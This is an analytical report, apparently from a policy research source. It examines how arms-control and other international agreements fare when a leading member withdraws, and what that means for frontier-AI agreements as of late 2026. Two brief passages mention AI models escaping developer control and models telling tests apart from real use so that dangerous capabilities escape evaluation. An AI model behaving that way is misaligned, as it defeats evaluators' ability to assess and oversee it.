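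National technical means (a state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence) had always supplied most of the evidence about the other side's forces. Satellites can count missile silos, submarines in port and bombers on airfields, but they cannot show how many warheads sit under a missile's nose cone.

The State Department reported with high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the New START limits in 2024. But it said Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and may have exceeded it by a small number at times. It could not certify that Russia was complying. The department called inspections and data updates "uniquely valuable" for checking warhead numbers, but acknowledged that they would not have removed all the uncertainty.

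The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* points out that this assessment came from national technical means, which shows how capable they are. They could apparently narrow the possible excess to a small number without Russian help. That may be enough for a government that fears only a large build-up, because a few extra warheads would not change the balance between arsenals of this size.

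Both countries can quickly add warheads to missiles they already have. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that Russia could add about 400 to its land-based missiles and another 200 to 300 to its submarines. The United States could add up to 400 on land and, more realistically, 400 to 500 at sea. This would take months or years and leave some signs, such as submarines returning to port for loading. But it would not require new silos, which are much easier to see from space.

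New START also prohibited each side from interfering with the other's national technical means, such as satellites. That prohibition ended with the treaty, so satellites may now find less than they did before. The federation suggests a new arrangement in which states would let satellites count their launchers and track their bombers. This would not require inspections of a rival's bases, which neither government would accept at present. However, counting launchers would still leave the number of warheads uncertain.

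### Expiry and the Shenzhen summit

New START allowed only one extension, of up to five years, and the two presidents used it in February 2021. The treaty therefore had to end on 5 February 2026. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to its central limits for another year, without verification. Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but he did not take up the offer. On the day the treaty expired, he called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty".

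There were soon reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, which Lewis and Stein (2026) described in *(Just Like) New START is Over*. But an American official, Christopher Yeaw, said on 17 February, "I know of no such agreement", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). Russia's foreign minister had said a few days earlier that Russia would hold its forces steady if the United States did the same. Both countries may still be showing restraint, but neither has made the other a promise that can be checked.

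Talks on a replacement had not begun by late September, when the Kremlin's spokesman said they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026)). On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China, and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Their statement contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

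The summit may still matter because Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate. But China has little reason to accept limits, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026), because it has just over 600 warheads while the other two have more than 5,000 each. A dialogue also does not restore any of the inspections or data exchanges.

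No other state could have continued New START's inspections after a withdrawal, because the United States and Russia were its only parties. Under its withdrawal clause, the treaty would terminate if either party left. Britain and France had no right to inspect Russian bases, and no international body held the data or employed the inspectors. An AI agreement between only the United States and China would have the same weakness. It might be easier to negotiate than a larger agreement, and it would cover most frontier development, but either government could end all the monitoring at once by withdrawing.

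### A sensor network built before its treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids every nuclear explosion, including underground tests. India alone nearly stopped it in August 1996 by blocking the final text at the negotiating conference in Geneva, which worked by consensus. Supporters took the same text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a majority vote on 10 September, as IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) recounts.

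They could not get around the treaty's entry-into-force threshold so easily. All 44 states listed in an annex, chosen because they had nuclear reactors, must ratify. Nine ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked this in 2023. The threshold gives each of these countries a veto, and after 30 years the treaty has still not entered into force.

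In November 1996 the signatories created a preparatory commission so that verification would be ready when the test ban treaty took effect. The commission, usually known as the CTBTO after the organisation it is preparing, has been installing and running monitoring stations ever since. The planned network has 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. The commission's head, Robert Floyd, told Rudaw in April 2026 that more than 90 per cent of it was complete.

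The stations use four methods:

- 170 seismic stations measure vibrations in the ground.
- 11 hydroacoustic stations listen for explosions in the oceans.
- 60 infrasound stations detect very low sound waves in the air.
- 80 radionuclide stations collect radioactive particles, and half of them are also meant to detect radioactive gases.

Seismic waves can show where and when an explosion happened and roughly how large it was, but a chemical explosion can produce similar waves. Radioactive gases such as xenon can confirm that an explosion was nuclear. The test ban's monitoring stations send their data to a centre in Vienna, which passes the raw data and its own analysis to the signatories. Each government decides for itself whether a test took place.

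### Detections and their limits

North Korea's nuclear tests have been the clearest trials of the network. The network detected all six declared tests, according to Floyd (2026), in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*. The first, in October 2006, yielded less than a kiloton and took place when many of the stations did not yet exist. About two weeks later, a station at Yellowknife in northern Canada picked up xenon that scientists traced to the test. North Korea had never joined the treaty and hosted none of the equipment.

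The network can identify nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb. Smaller tests are harder to identify. In February 2026 American officials accused China of conducting a secret test on 22 June 2020 and muffling its signal, which China denied. ThePrint reported that the accusation relied on data from a CTBTO station in Kazakhstan.

Floyd (2026) confirmed that the network had recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart, but said they were far below the 500-tonne level. Other governments had the same recordings as the United States, so they could examine the claim instead of having to trust American intelligence, but the data alone could not establish what caused the events.

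An on-site inspection might have settled it. Once the treaty is in force, any member can request one, and inspectors can search up to 1,000 square kilometres if at least 30 of the 51 members of the executive council agree, so China could not veto it. Until then, nobody has a right to inspect, and the commission can only hold practice inspections. It chose Namibia to host a large field exercise in 2026, according to the CTBTO.

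### Russia's revocation and the American position

President Putin signed the law revoking Russia's ratification in November 2023, saying that Russia should match the United States, which had never ratified. Russia remained a signatory and continued to host stations and send data. The revocation made entry into force less likely but had little practical effect on the monitoring network, which does not require ratification.

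The American position is also mixed. The United States signed the treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999 and the Trump administration opposes it. Late in 2025, both the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). Yet American officials used the commission's data to accuse China. The United States gets evidence from stations in places where it could not easily put its own, and as a signatory it would receive that evidence even if it tested again.

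Open Skies collapsed partly over this kind of one-sided access, but the test-ban network has avoided that dispute. Its stations record earthquakes, sounds and airborne particles, and most of this data reveals little about a country's military unless that country tests a weapon. Governments therefore have much less reason to object when a state that rejects the treaty receives the data. Photographs of air bases are more sensitive, and results from tests of a frontier AI model would be more sensitive still.

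Money is a more obvious weakness. The United States owes a little over a fifth of the commission's assessed budget. By 21 June 2026, 91 states had paid their full dues for the year, but the United States had not, according to the CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026). The Washington Times (2007) reported that the United States lost its vote in May 2007 after building up $38 million in unpaid dues since 2002, more than its share of a full year's budget. The network kept growing despite those arrears. A longer refusal to pay would do more harm, since stations need constant maintenance, but other signatories could afford to cover the gap.

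Lost American or Russian stations would be harder to replace than lost funding. Each government hosts more than 30 facilities and can switch them off. After an explosion at a Russian missile test site in August 2019, several Russian radionuclide stations stopped sending data, and American officials suspected that Russia was hiding what had happened. Even so, seismic waves from a large test would reach stations in other countries, which the testing state does not control. Data centres are visible from space, but a training run inside one produces no comparable signal that neighbouring countries could detect.

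## What decides whether an agreement outlives its strongest member

The Pacific trade pact recovered within two years of losing the United States, while Open Skies is still in force but has very little left to observe. A few famous cases can't show which outcome is more common or why, so political scientists have collected hundreds of exits and compared what happened afterwards. Economists and game theorists have worked out when the remaining members would still gain from keeping their promises.

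### How organisations fare after an exit

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, followed 532 intergovernmental organisations from 1909 to 2014. They counted an organisation as dead if it had fewer than three members, held no full meeting for ten years or closed its secretariat, unless it continued under a successor. By this definition, 136 died.

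They used survival analysis to estimate whether an organisation was more likely to die in the year after a member announced its withdrawal. They allowed for differences in region, purpose and size, and for the world wars. On average, a withdrawal made no clear difference to the risk. Nor did the risk clearly rise when several members left together, although such exits were too rare for a precise estimate.

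Which member left mattered more. After a founding member announced its exit, the risk of death was about five times as high as otherwise. After an economically powerful member did, the estimated risk fell almost to zero. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that a powerful state's exit can push the remaining members into reforms, or free them from a member that had been obstructing them.

The result for powerful states is weaker than it looks. Only 51 organisations lost a powerful member, and five of those eventually died. An estimated risk of almost zero usually means that no deaths happened to occur in the year after an exit, which is not good evidence that the exit protected the organisation. "Powerful" also included any of an organisation's three largest economies, so many of these states were not the member their organisation relied on most.

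The result for founders may partly reflect organisations that were already failing. The International Tin Council, for example, tried to keep tin prices stable. Demand fell in the early 1980s, and the United States and Brazil, both founding members, declined to join its new treaty in 1982. The council could not stop prices from collapsing in 1985, and it closed in 1990. New technology and tin from non-members would probably have made it fail even if both countries had joined.

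The International Bauxite Association is closer to an AI agreement, because one member did so much of the activity it was meant to manage. Australia mined 30 per cent of the world's bauxite, the ore used to make aluminium, and announced in 1991 that it was leaving. The association dissolved later that decade.

Of the states that withdraw, 40 per cent later rejoin according to the 2024 article, and about half according to a more recent brief by the same authors. Organisations were more likely to survive if the departing state returned, but this doesn't show that the prospect of a return helps them survive, because a state can rejoin only an organisation that still exists.

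The brief *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) draws on 488 exits, including suspensions. States were more likely to withdraw when their preferences had diverged from other members' or when their power was declining. Many were trying to force a change in the organisation, and by some calculations states never carried out about 90 per cent of their threats to leave.

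One state's exit does not usually cause others to leave, but a powerful state's exit makes further exits more likely. The UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) lost a quarter of its budget when the United States left in 1996. It cut staff and restructured, which persuaded Britain and Germany to stay, and Denmark and Switzerland promised extra money. But Britain left in 2012, and eight more countries, including Denmark, had left by 2017. UNIDO still exists, so a study that looked only at whether organisations died would count all these exits as harmless.

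### Replacement leaders and permanent staff

In *After Exit*, Heinkelmann-Wild examined 115 cases between 1945 and 2020 in which the United States ended its support for an international organisation or treaty. He included refusals to ratify and complete cuts in funding as well as formal withdrawals. For each case he compared the ten years before with the ten years after, where enough time had passed. He classed an institution as resilient if its membership, its members' commitment and its regular meetings all held steady or increased, and as decaying if any of them declined.

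By this test, 65 per cent of the institutions were resilient. The figure was 80 per cent for organisations and 55 per cent for treaties. He then estimated how several characteristics changed an institution's chance of being resilient.

| Characteristic | Change in the chance of resilience |
|---|---|
| One-unit rise on an index of institutional strength | +38 percentage points |
| United States essential to solving the problem, or working against the institution after leaving | −29 points |
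| Institution concerned with human rights | +28 points |
| Each additional powerful member | +2.5 points |

The index measures whether an institution has precise and binding rules, a large independent secretariat, and powers to monitor members, settle disputes and enforce decisions. Adding one powerful member makes little difference to the chance of resilience, but going from none to the largest number in the data raised it by about 62 percentage points.

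An agreement on frontier AI would start at a disadvantage because the United States is essential to the problem and few other states have leading AI companies. Its drafters could do little about either fact, but they could give the agreement precise rules and a capable secretariat.

The estimate for American importance needs some caution because Heinkelmann-Wild judged it from newspapers, think-tank reports and academic studies, many presumably written after the outcome was known. A writer who had watched an institution fail would be more likely to describe the United States as essential to it. Heinkelmann-Wild also found no significant effect when he tested a large staff or precise rules separately, so the study gives little guidance on which part of a strong institution to build first.

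Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, found that organisations with more staff were more likely to survive. They studied 150 organisations between 1815 and 2014, of which 36 died, 16 gave way to successors and nine merged into other bodies. After 1945, the risk of death was about 90 per cent lower for organisations with more than 50 permanent staff. Only four organisations of that size died in the whole sample, including the League of Nations and Comecon, the Soviet-led economic bloc.

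A large secretariat can broker compromises between governments, find new work when the old work runs out, and raise money elsewhere. When the United States stopped funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees in 2018, the agency's staff persuaded other governments to increase their pledges. But governments also give more staff to organisations they already value, so some of the large organisations might have survived with fewer staff. Debre and Dijkstra also classed an organisation as small if nothing in the literature suggested a sizeable staff. Records are poorer for organisations that died, so this could exaggerate the link between small staffs and death.

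The study found no sign that clauses on withdrawal or amendment helped organisations survive. Only about a quarter of organisations lacked such clauses, which left few for comparison, and the study covered all causes of death, not just the loss of a leading member. This finding is therefore weak evidence against careful drafting, but it also doesn't support the idea that a good exit clause can save an organisation by itself.

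Organisations were also most likely to die in their first few decades. An AI agreement whose largest member left soon after signing would have had little time to build up a staff or get its members used to working together.

### What survival leaves out

In *Multilateralismus ohne Amerika?* (2025), an essay based on his doctoral thesis, Heinkelmann-Wild later sorted 110 American exits into three outcomes instead of two. Other states' support remained stable in 32 cases, 62 institutions survived but weakened, and 16 failed.

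About 85 per cent of the institutions survived, but about 71 per cent either weakened or failed. His earlier study classed 65 per cent as resilient. The two studies cover much the same history, so most of the difference between their results probably comes from how he defined success.

The Open Skies treaty is still in force, but Heinkelmann-Wild lists it as a failure because it lost its purpose once Russia left too.

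The studies also don't measure whether an institution reduced the problem it was meant to solve, and Debre and Dijkstra acknowledge that survival is weak evidence of effectiveness. The International Coffee Organization survived the United States' exit in 1993, and the United States rejoined in 2005. But in 1989 its members had abandoned the export quotas that once supported coffee prices, and they never restored them. For an AI agreement, a more useful measure than survival would be whether developers in the remaining countries still tested their models, reported incidents and stayed within the agreement's limits.

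The data on organisations may also be a poor match for AI. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas write in Good Authority that their dataset excludes treaties without a permanent headquarters, such as New START, and the Paris Agreement. Governments might well choose a similar arrangement for AI, and Heinkelmann-Wild's figures suggest that treaties cope less well with withdrawal than organisations do.

### Which institutions the United States leaves

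Heinkelmann-Wild argues that even under Trump, the United States has mostly left institutions where it could neither shape nor block decisions, such as the UN Human Rights Council. It stayed in the World Trade Organization, where it could block appointments, and in the Security Council, where it has a veto. It also stayed in NATO and the World Bank, where it has great influence, though it made threats and demanded changes.

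The institutions that the United States left were therefore often built to work without its approval. Their survival is weaker evidence about whether an agreement designed around American companies and chips would survive a US withdrawal.

American spending suggests the same. The Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, compared the organisations that the United States funded in 2023 with those it has since left. The 22 it left had received about 4 per cent of its spending on international organisations. Without the World Health Organization and UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, the share was under 1 per cent.

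Some organisations had also prepared for an American withdrawal. The United States once paid over 20 per cent of UNESCO's budget, but UNESCO had reduced this to about 8 per cent by the time of the latest withdrawal, which takes effect on 31 December 2026. Heinkelmann-Wild described the change in an interview with his university, LMU Munich, *As US disengagement puts global institutions to the test, what's sustaining them* (2025). UNESCO had already lost American membership twice, whereas an AI agreement would have no such experience the first time its largest member withdrew.

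The past may also be a poor guide to the present. In *Second Attempt at America First*, Dijkstra (2026) argues that Trump's second term threatens more organisations than his first and is moving faster. It is also weakening the American government agencies that supply many organisations with expertise. Dijkstra expects organisations to shrink and perhaps merge, but to remain relevant unless the United States joins China and Russia in overthrowing the whole system, which he thinks is unlikely.

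Heinkelmann-Wild told LMU that European governments have been slower to fill the gaps this time. He blamed the rise of right-wing populists, the economic damage from the pandemic, and the war in Ukraine, which has diverted money to defence and made governments afraid to provoke Washington. In his theory, an agreement's survival depends on other states being willing to lead, so the theory now gives less reason for optimism than his historical figures do.

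### Cooperation without a dominant state

In the 1970s the economist Charles Kindleberger and others argued that an open world economy needs one dominant state to pay for it and make other states follow its rules. Political scientists call this hegemonic stability theory. It implies that cooperation will decay when the dominant state declines or loses interest.

The political scientist Robert Keohane disagreed in *After Hegemony* (1984), arguing that institutions are hard to create but easier to maintain. They give members information about one another's actions and a reputation to protect, and they make each new bargain easier to negotiate. States with enough common interests may therefore maintain an institution they could not have built without the dominant state.

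However, Keohane was writing about the decline of American power, and a declining leader can still be a member that follows the rules, attends meetings and shares its data. If the leading AI state withdrew, the other members would lose all of that while the state was still at the height of its power.

In the 1970s, the economist Thomas Schelling asked how small a group could be and still gain from cooperating if everyone else did nothing. He called this minimum size *k*. In a group smaller than *k*, each member loses more from its own restraint than it gains from the restraint of the whole group.

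In 1985, Duncan Snidal applied the idea to relations between states. He showed that a few medium-sized states could keep cooperation going after a dominant state declined, if together they were large enough. Everyone could even end up better off, because the other states can leave most of the work to a dominant state but have to contribute themselves once it declines.

### A worked example

Suppose five states agree to limit how they train frontier models. One state has half of the world's training activity, and the other four have an eighth each. If the limits covered all of this activity, each state would gain 10 in arbitrary units, and the gain is proportional to the share covered. Each state loses 3 by keeping the limits.

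When all five states take part, each has a net gain of 10 − 3 = 7. If the largest member leaves, the other four cover only half of the activity. Each then receives 5 and gives up 3, for a net gain of 2, which is less than before but still better than having no agreement.

If the largest member had three-quarters of the activity, the others would cover only a quarter. Each would gain 2.5 from the limits and give up 3 to keep them, so they would do better to drop them. In this example, the agreement stops being worthwhile once the departing member's share exceeds 70 per cent.

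The departing state may also expand its activity, because customers, engineers and investors move to the country that has no limits on it. If that state started with half the activity, the remaining members' benefit of 5 could fall by 40 per cent, to 3, before cooperation stopped being worthwhile for them.

On these figures, the largest member has no reason to leave. It would save the cost of 3 but lose the benefit of 5 that its own restraint provides, so its net gain would fall from 7 to 5. A government that leaves must see the figures differently. It may think the danger is smaller, or that restraint costs it far more because it is ahead. This fits von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's finding that states tend to leave after their preferences diverge from those of the other members.

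### Why the remaining members might leave too

The remaining four states gain as a group from restraint, but each has a reason to leave it to the others. One state's restraint covers an eighth of the activity, so that state gains only 1.25 from its own restraint and gives up 3.

The economist Scott Barrett studied this problem in environmental treaties in the 1990s. In his account, an agreement is self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. A state's choice to stay therefore depends on what the others would do if it left.

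| States keeping the limits | Benefit to each | Net gain to each | What a state would get by leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 5 | 2 | 3.75, because the other three would continue |
| Three | 3.75 | 0.75 | 0, because the other two would stop |
| Two | 2.5 | −0.5 | More than by staying |

With four members, any one can leave and still benefit from the restraint of the other three, but once only three remain, another departure would end the agreement, so all three stay. Three is also Schelling's *k* for these states. Without a penalty for leaving, the agreement would probably lose a second member and then hold at three.

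Each member gets 2 by staying and 3.75 by leaving while the others continue, so a penalty of more than 1.75 for leaving could keep all four in the agreement. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions worked this way. Alternatively, the agreement could end the limits for everyone if any member leaves. But the other three would still gain 0.75 each by continuing, so they would be tempted to sign a new agreement, and a member considering leaving would know that.

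Barrett reached the discouraging general conclusion that agreements many states will keep voluntarily tend to achieve little more than the states would have achieved separately. A small change to the example shows why. If the largest member's expansion cancelled 30 per cent of the benefit, four states would receive 3.5 each and gain 0.5, while three would receive about 2.6 each and lose. All four would stay because the agreement would end if any of them left, but they would gain very little from it.

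Less burdensome duties are much easier to sustain. If a duty brought the same benefit but its burden on each state were only 1, each state would perform it whatever the others did, because its own contribution would be worth 1.25 to it. Safety tests and incident reports are probably closer to this case than limits on training are, since they don't require a developer to give up a more capable model.

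### How AI may break the model

The example assumes that covering half of the activity removes half of the danger. This is roughly true of carbon dioxide, since a tonne does about the same damage wherever it comes from. But it may be badly wrong for AI, because one unrestrained developer might be able to cause all of the harm.

Barrett has described smallpox as this kind of weakest-link problem. The world was not free of the disease until Somalia, the last country where it was spreading, stopped it in 1977. Until then, countries that had eliminated smallpox had to keep guarding against it. If a single AI system could cause a global catastrophe, an agreement covering every developer except the most advanced one might likewise leave most of the danger in place.

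Restraining only the remaining countries' developers could still be worthwhile, depending on how dangerous the departing state's developers are by themselves. Suppose each group, if unrestrained, has an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The combined risk is then 19 per cent, and restraining one group cuts it by nearly half, to 10 per cent.

But if each group has a 90 per cent chance, the combined risk is 99 per cent, and restraining one group cuts it only to 90 per cent. On the example's scale, each state would gain about 0.9 from that restraint and still give up 3. The remaining members would therefore have the least reason to continue when the danger was greatest, unless they could also influence the state that left. Nobody can measure these probabilities, and governments that estimate them differently will disagree about whether to stay.

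Other harms from AI fit the original assumption more closely. Fraud, faulty medical advice and many accidents increase with the number of people using unsafe systems. Rules that make systems safer in half of the world's markets would prevent many of these harms, whatever the largest member did.

The loss from restraint may not stay at 3 either. If the departing state turned its lead into military or economic power, the others would lose more for every month they held back. Once the loss rose above 5, the four states in the example would have no reason to continue. But a state that left because it feared being overtaken might slow down if its rivals kept their limits, although they would need some way to prove they were doing so.

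The remaining members would also be very unequal, since China has most of the frontier development outside the United States. Suppose the United States had 50 per cent of the activity, China 40, and two other states 5 each. China would gain 4 from its own restraint and lose 3, so it would benefit from keeping the limits even if no one else did. If China left too, the other two would cover only a tenth of the activity and would have to abandon the limits. After an American exit, such an agreement would depend on China almost as heavily as it had depended on the United States.

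Fear of a catastrophe sometimes holds a group together. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), by Barrett and the economist Astrid Dannenberg, reports an experiment in which players contributed money to avoid a shared disaster. When players knew exactly how much the group had to contribute, they usually contributed enough, because each saw that a shortfall would hurt everyone. When they knew only a range, cooperation collapsed.

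Governments negotiating over AI are in the less favourable position because nobody knows how capable a system must be to cause a catastrophe. An agreement can set a precise limit on training, but the limit would help hold the remaining members together only if they believed that crossing it was dangerous.

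## AI agreements between governments as of late 2026

No agreement between governments yet limits the training of frontier models. Governments have agreed to review the science together, compare testing methods, protect human rights and warn one another about serious incidents. The United States takes part in some of these arrangements and opposes others. The only treaty among them is the Council of Europe's AI convention, which the United States has signed but not ratified. The United States could therefore leave any of these arrangements without a notice period.

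| Arrangement | Members | Legal force | Host or organiser | American position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Nominees from about 30 countries and organisations | None | Britain and a Quebec research institute | Declined to back the 2026 edition |
| UN scientific panel and dialogue | 40 experts; all UN members | Cannot bind states | United Nations | Voted against appointing the panel |
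| Network of AI institutes | Nine countries and the EU | None | Britain coordinates | Member |
| Council of Europe convention | Over a dozen signatories and the EU | Binds states that ratify | Council of Europe | Signed in 2024 |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Two | Political commitment | The two governments | Founder |
| Pax Silica | The United States and its partners | Political commitment | United States | Leader |

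### Two scientific reviews

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. It reviews research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how developers can manage them. The United States backed the first edition, in January 2025, but not the second, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published in February 2026. The second edition lists advisory panel nominees from 29 countries, including China, and from the EU, the UN and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies.

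The lack of an American nominee made little difference to the report. Nominees only comment on drafts, and the writers decide what goes in. (At the IPCC, by contrast, governments approve the main summaries line by line.) Two of the four core writers work at Harvard and Stanford, and the reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The secretariat has nine staff from Britain's AI Security Institute and five from Mila, the Quebec institute. A British withdrawal would therefore disrupt the report more than the American one has.

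The report depends more on what American companies choose to publish than on who sits on its panel. Its writers summarise existing research and have no power to demand unpublished test results, so they would have less to summarise if American developers released less about their models. Bengio and colleagues warn that even published tests may miss dangerous capabilities, because models now more often distinguish tests from real use.

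The UN General Assembly created a similar body in August 2025, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity and report every year. It also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments can discuss the panel's findings. Neither body can make rules. The Assembly scheduled the Dialogue's meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

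The United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, joined only by Paraguay, and lost 117 to 2. Two American academics joined the panel anyway. A general shortage of cash at the UN is a more practical threat, because it could slow the panel's work. The United States is responsible for 22 per cent of the UN's regular budget and had fallen about two billion dollars behind on its payments by early 2026.

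Having two reviews gives governments some protection if they lose one. The Safety Report narrowed its scope in 2026 to risks at the frontier, partly to complement the UN panel, but the two still overlap in other ways. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the Safety Report, has also co-chaired the UN panel. Both reviews also depend heavily on the same published research, so a second review would not make up for evidence that companies withheld.

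### Shared testing methods

Several governments have set up institutes to test advanced AI models. In November 2024 they formed an international network, with the United States as its first chair. Its ten members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States; China is not a member.

In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The British government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025) attributed the new name to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The American and British institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names that year. By dropping the word from the network's name too,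 the other members may have made it easier for the Trump administration to keep the United States, their most important partner, in the network.

The United States was still a member when the network met in Seoul in 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network had just completed its first joint guidance, which advises independent evaluators on how to:

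- define what a test is for and choose suitable benchmarks;
- keep settings and scoring consistent, so that results from different evaluators are comparable;
- find out the most a model can do, for example by improving its instructions or giving it tools;
- keep proper logs and track down errors.

These are methods, not findings about particular models, and members have been more cautious about sensitive results. The Canadian institute argued for as much openness as possible but would withhold details that could help an attacker, such as test data on chemical and biological weapons.

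If the United States left, it and the other nine members could all keep using the guidance, because it is public. The nine would lack American expertise in the next round. The guidance complements a document from NIST, the American standards agency, and the American institute has tested unreleased models from leading companies. Britain has also tested such models under voluntary arrangements with those companies, so the network would still have some experience with frontier models. The lost American experience would be harder to replace if American companies also stopped cooperating with Britain.

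### A treaty on human rights

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe can join. The United States signed on the first day, under President Biden, and Canada, Japan and others signed later.

The convention requires its parties to ensure that AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It covers public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, each government can either apply the convention's rules or address the risks in another way. American negotiators had pressed for this flexibility. The convention also exempts national security and most research and development, so it would barely apply to training a frontier model before release.

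The other signatories made concessions to a country that may never ratify, as members of the original Pacific trade pact did. But the concessions do less harm here, because a government that wants stricter rules for companies can pass them at home.

The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. The threshold gives no extra weight to large economies or AI powers, so the United States cannot keep the convention from taking effect. At the end of 2025 it still had fewer than five ratifications, as much because of slow procedures elsewhere as because of the United States.

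A party to the Council of Europe's AI convention can leave on roughly three months' notice. The United States has signed but not ratified it, so it does not need to give notice. Its only obligation is not to undermine the treaty's purpose, and it can end that obligation by announcing that it will not ratify. After any withdrawal, the remaining parties would still have to report to one another on how they apply the convention, and the Council of Europe would still host their meetings. The convention is legally the sturdiest of the existing arrangements, but it is one of the least relevant to catastrophic risks from frontier models.

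### The incident channel between Washington and Beijing

The AI communication channel that the United States and China agreed to set up comes closest to addressing frontier risks, but it is also the most fragile arrangement. American officials suggested opening one in May 2026, before a summit in Beijing, as Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) reported. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel when they met in Washington a few days later.

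A White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a regular Super Intelligence Dialogue between the United States and China "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", and a separate channel for incidents. "Super intelligence" usually means AI far beyond human ability, but the Trump administration uses the term for AI in general.

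The US and Chinese governments both announced an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026) reported that Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi said Trump and Xi had agreed to make good use of their AI dialogue mechanisms and jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

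Neither government has made clear what counts as an incident. A cyberattack by an AI system that had escaped its developer's control presumably would count, but a dangerous result in a laboratory test might not. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. A government can delay an embarrassing report much more easily if nobody has defined when it must send one.

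### What the Shenzhen meeting settled

On 10 November Bessent said that the next round, in Shenzhen, would cover more than incidents. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), but he was not describing a signed commitment. Such an exchange could be useful even between rivals, because a better test for dangerous behaviour does not by itself make a model more powerful.

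Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump then told NBC that both were interested in superintelligence and thought at least minimum guardrails would be good, but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

The next day Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In 2024 Biden and Xi had affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement Bessent described is broader, but he referred to both "any military decisions" and "major military actions", and the second phrase covers much less.

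| Point | Where it comes from | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue | White House fact sheet, September | How it will work and what it should produce |
| Incident channel | Announcements by both governments, September | Which incidents to report, and how fast |
| Exchange of testing practices | Bessent's speech before Shenzhen | What each side will hand over |
| Minimum guardrails | Trump's interview after Shenzhen | What they are |
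| Humans in military decisions | Bessent's interview after Shenzhen | Which decisions, and how to check |

The meeting did not resolve the dispute over chips. Three days earlier the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. The consultant George Chen said that farm trade was much easier to advance than AI or export controls (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

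Like New START, the channel has only two parties and would end if either left. Other countries have no right to receive the alerts, so neither Britain nor Japan could take over a departing government's role.

A government could withdraw without announcing it, simply by no longer answering. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, so the line of communication between the two countries failed in the kind of crisis such lines are meant for.

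The hotline between Washington and Moscow is a more hopeful precedent. It dates from 1963 and has outlasted most of their arms treaties. A warning takes little effort to send, and both sides gain if it stops one of them from mistaking an accident for an attack. An incident channel therefore has a better chance of surviving a quarrel than a limit on training would. The channel would still be safer if the two governments kept it separate from talks on chips and tariffs, where each has reasons to walk out.

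### Groups led by China and the United States

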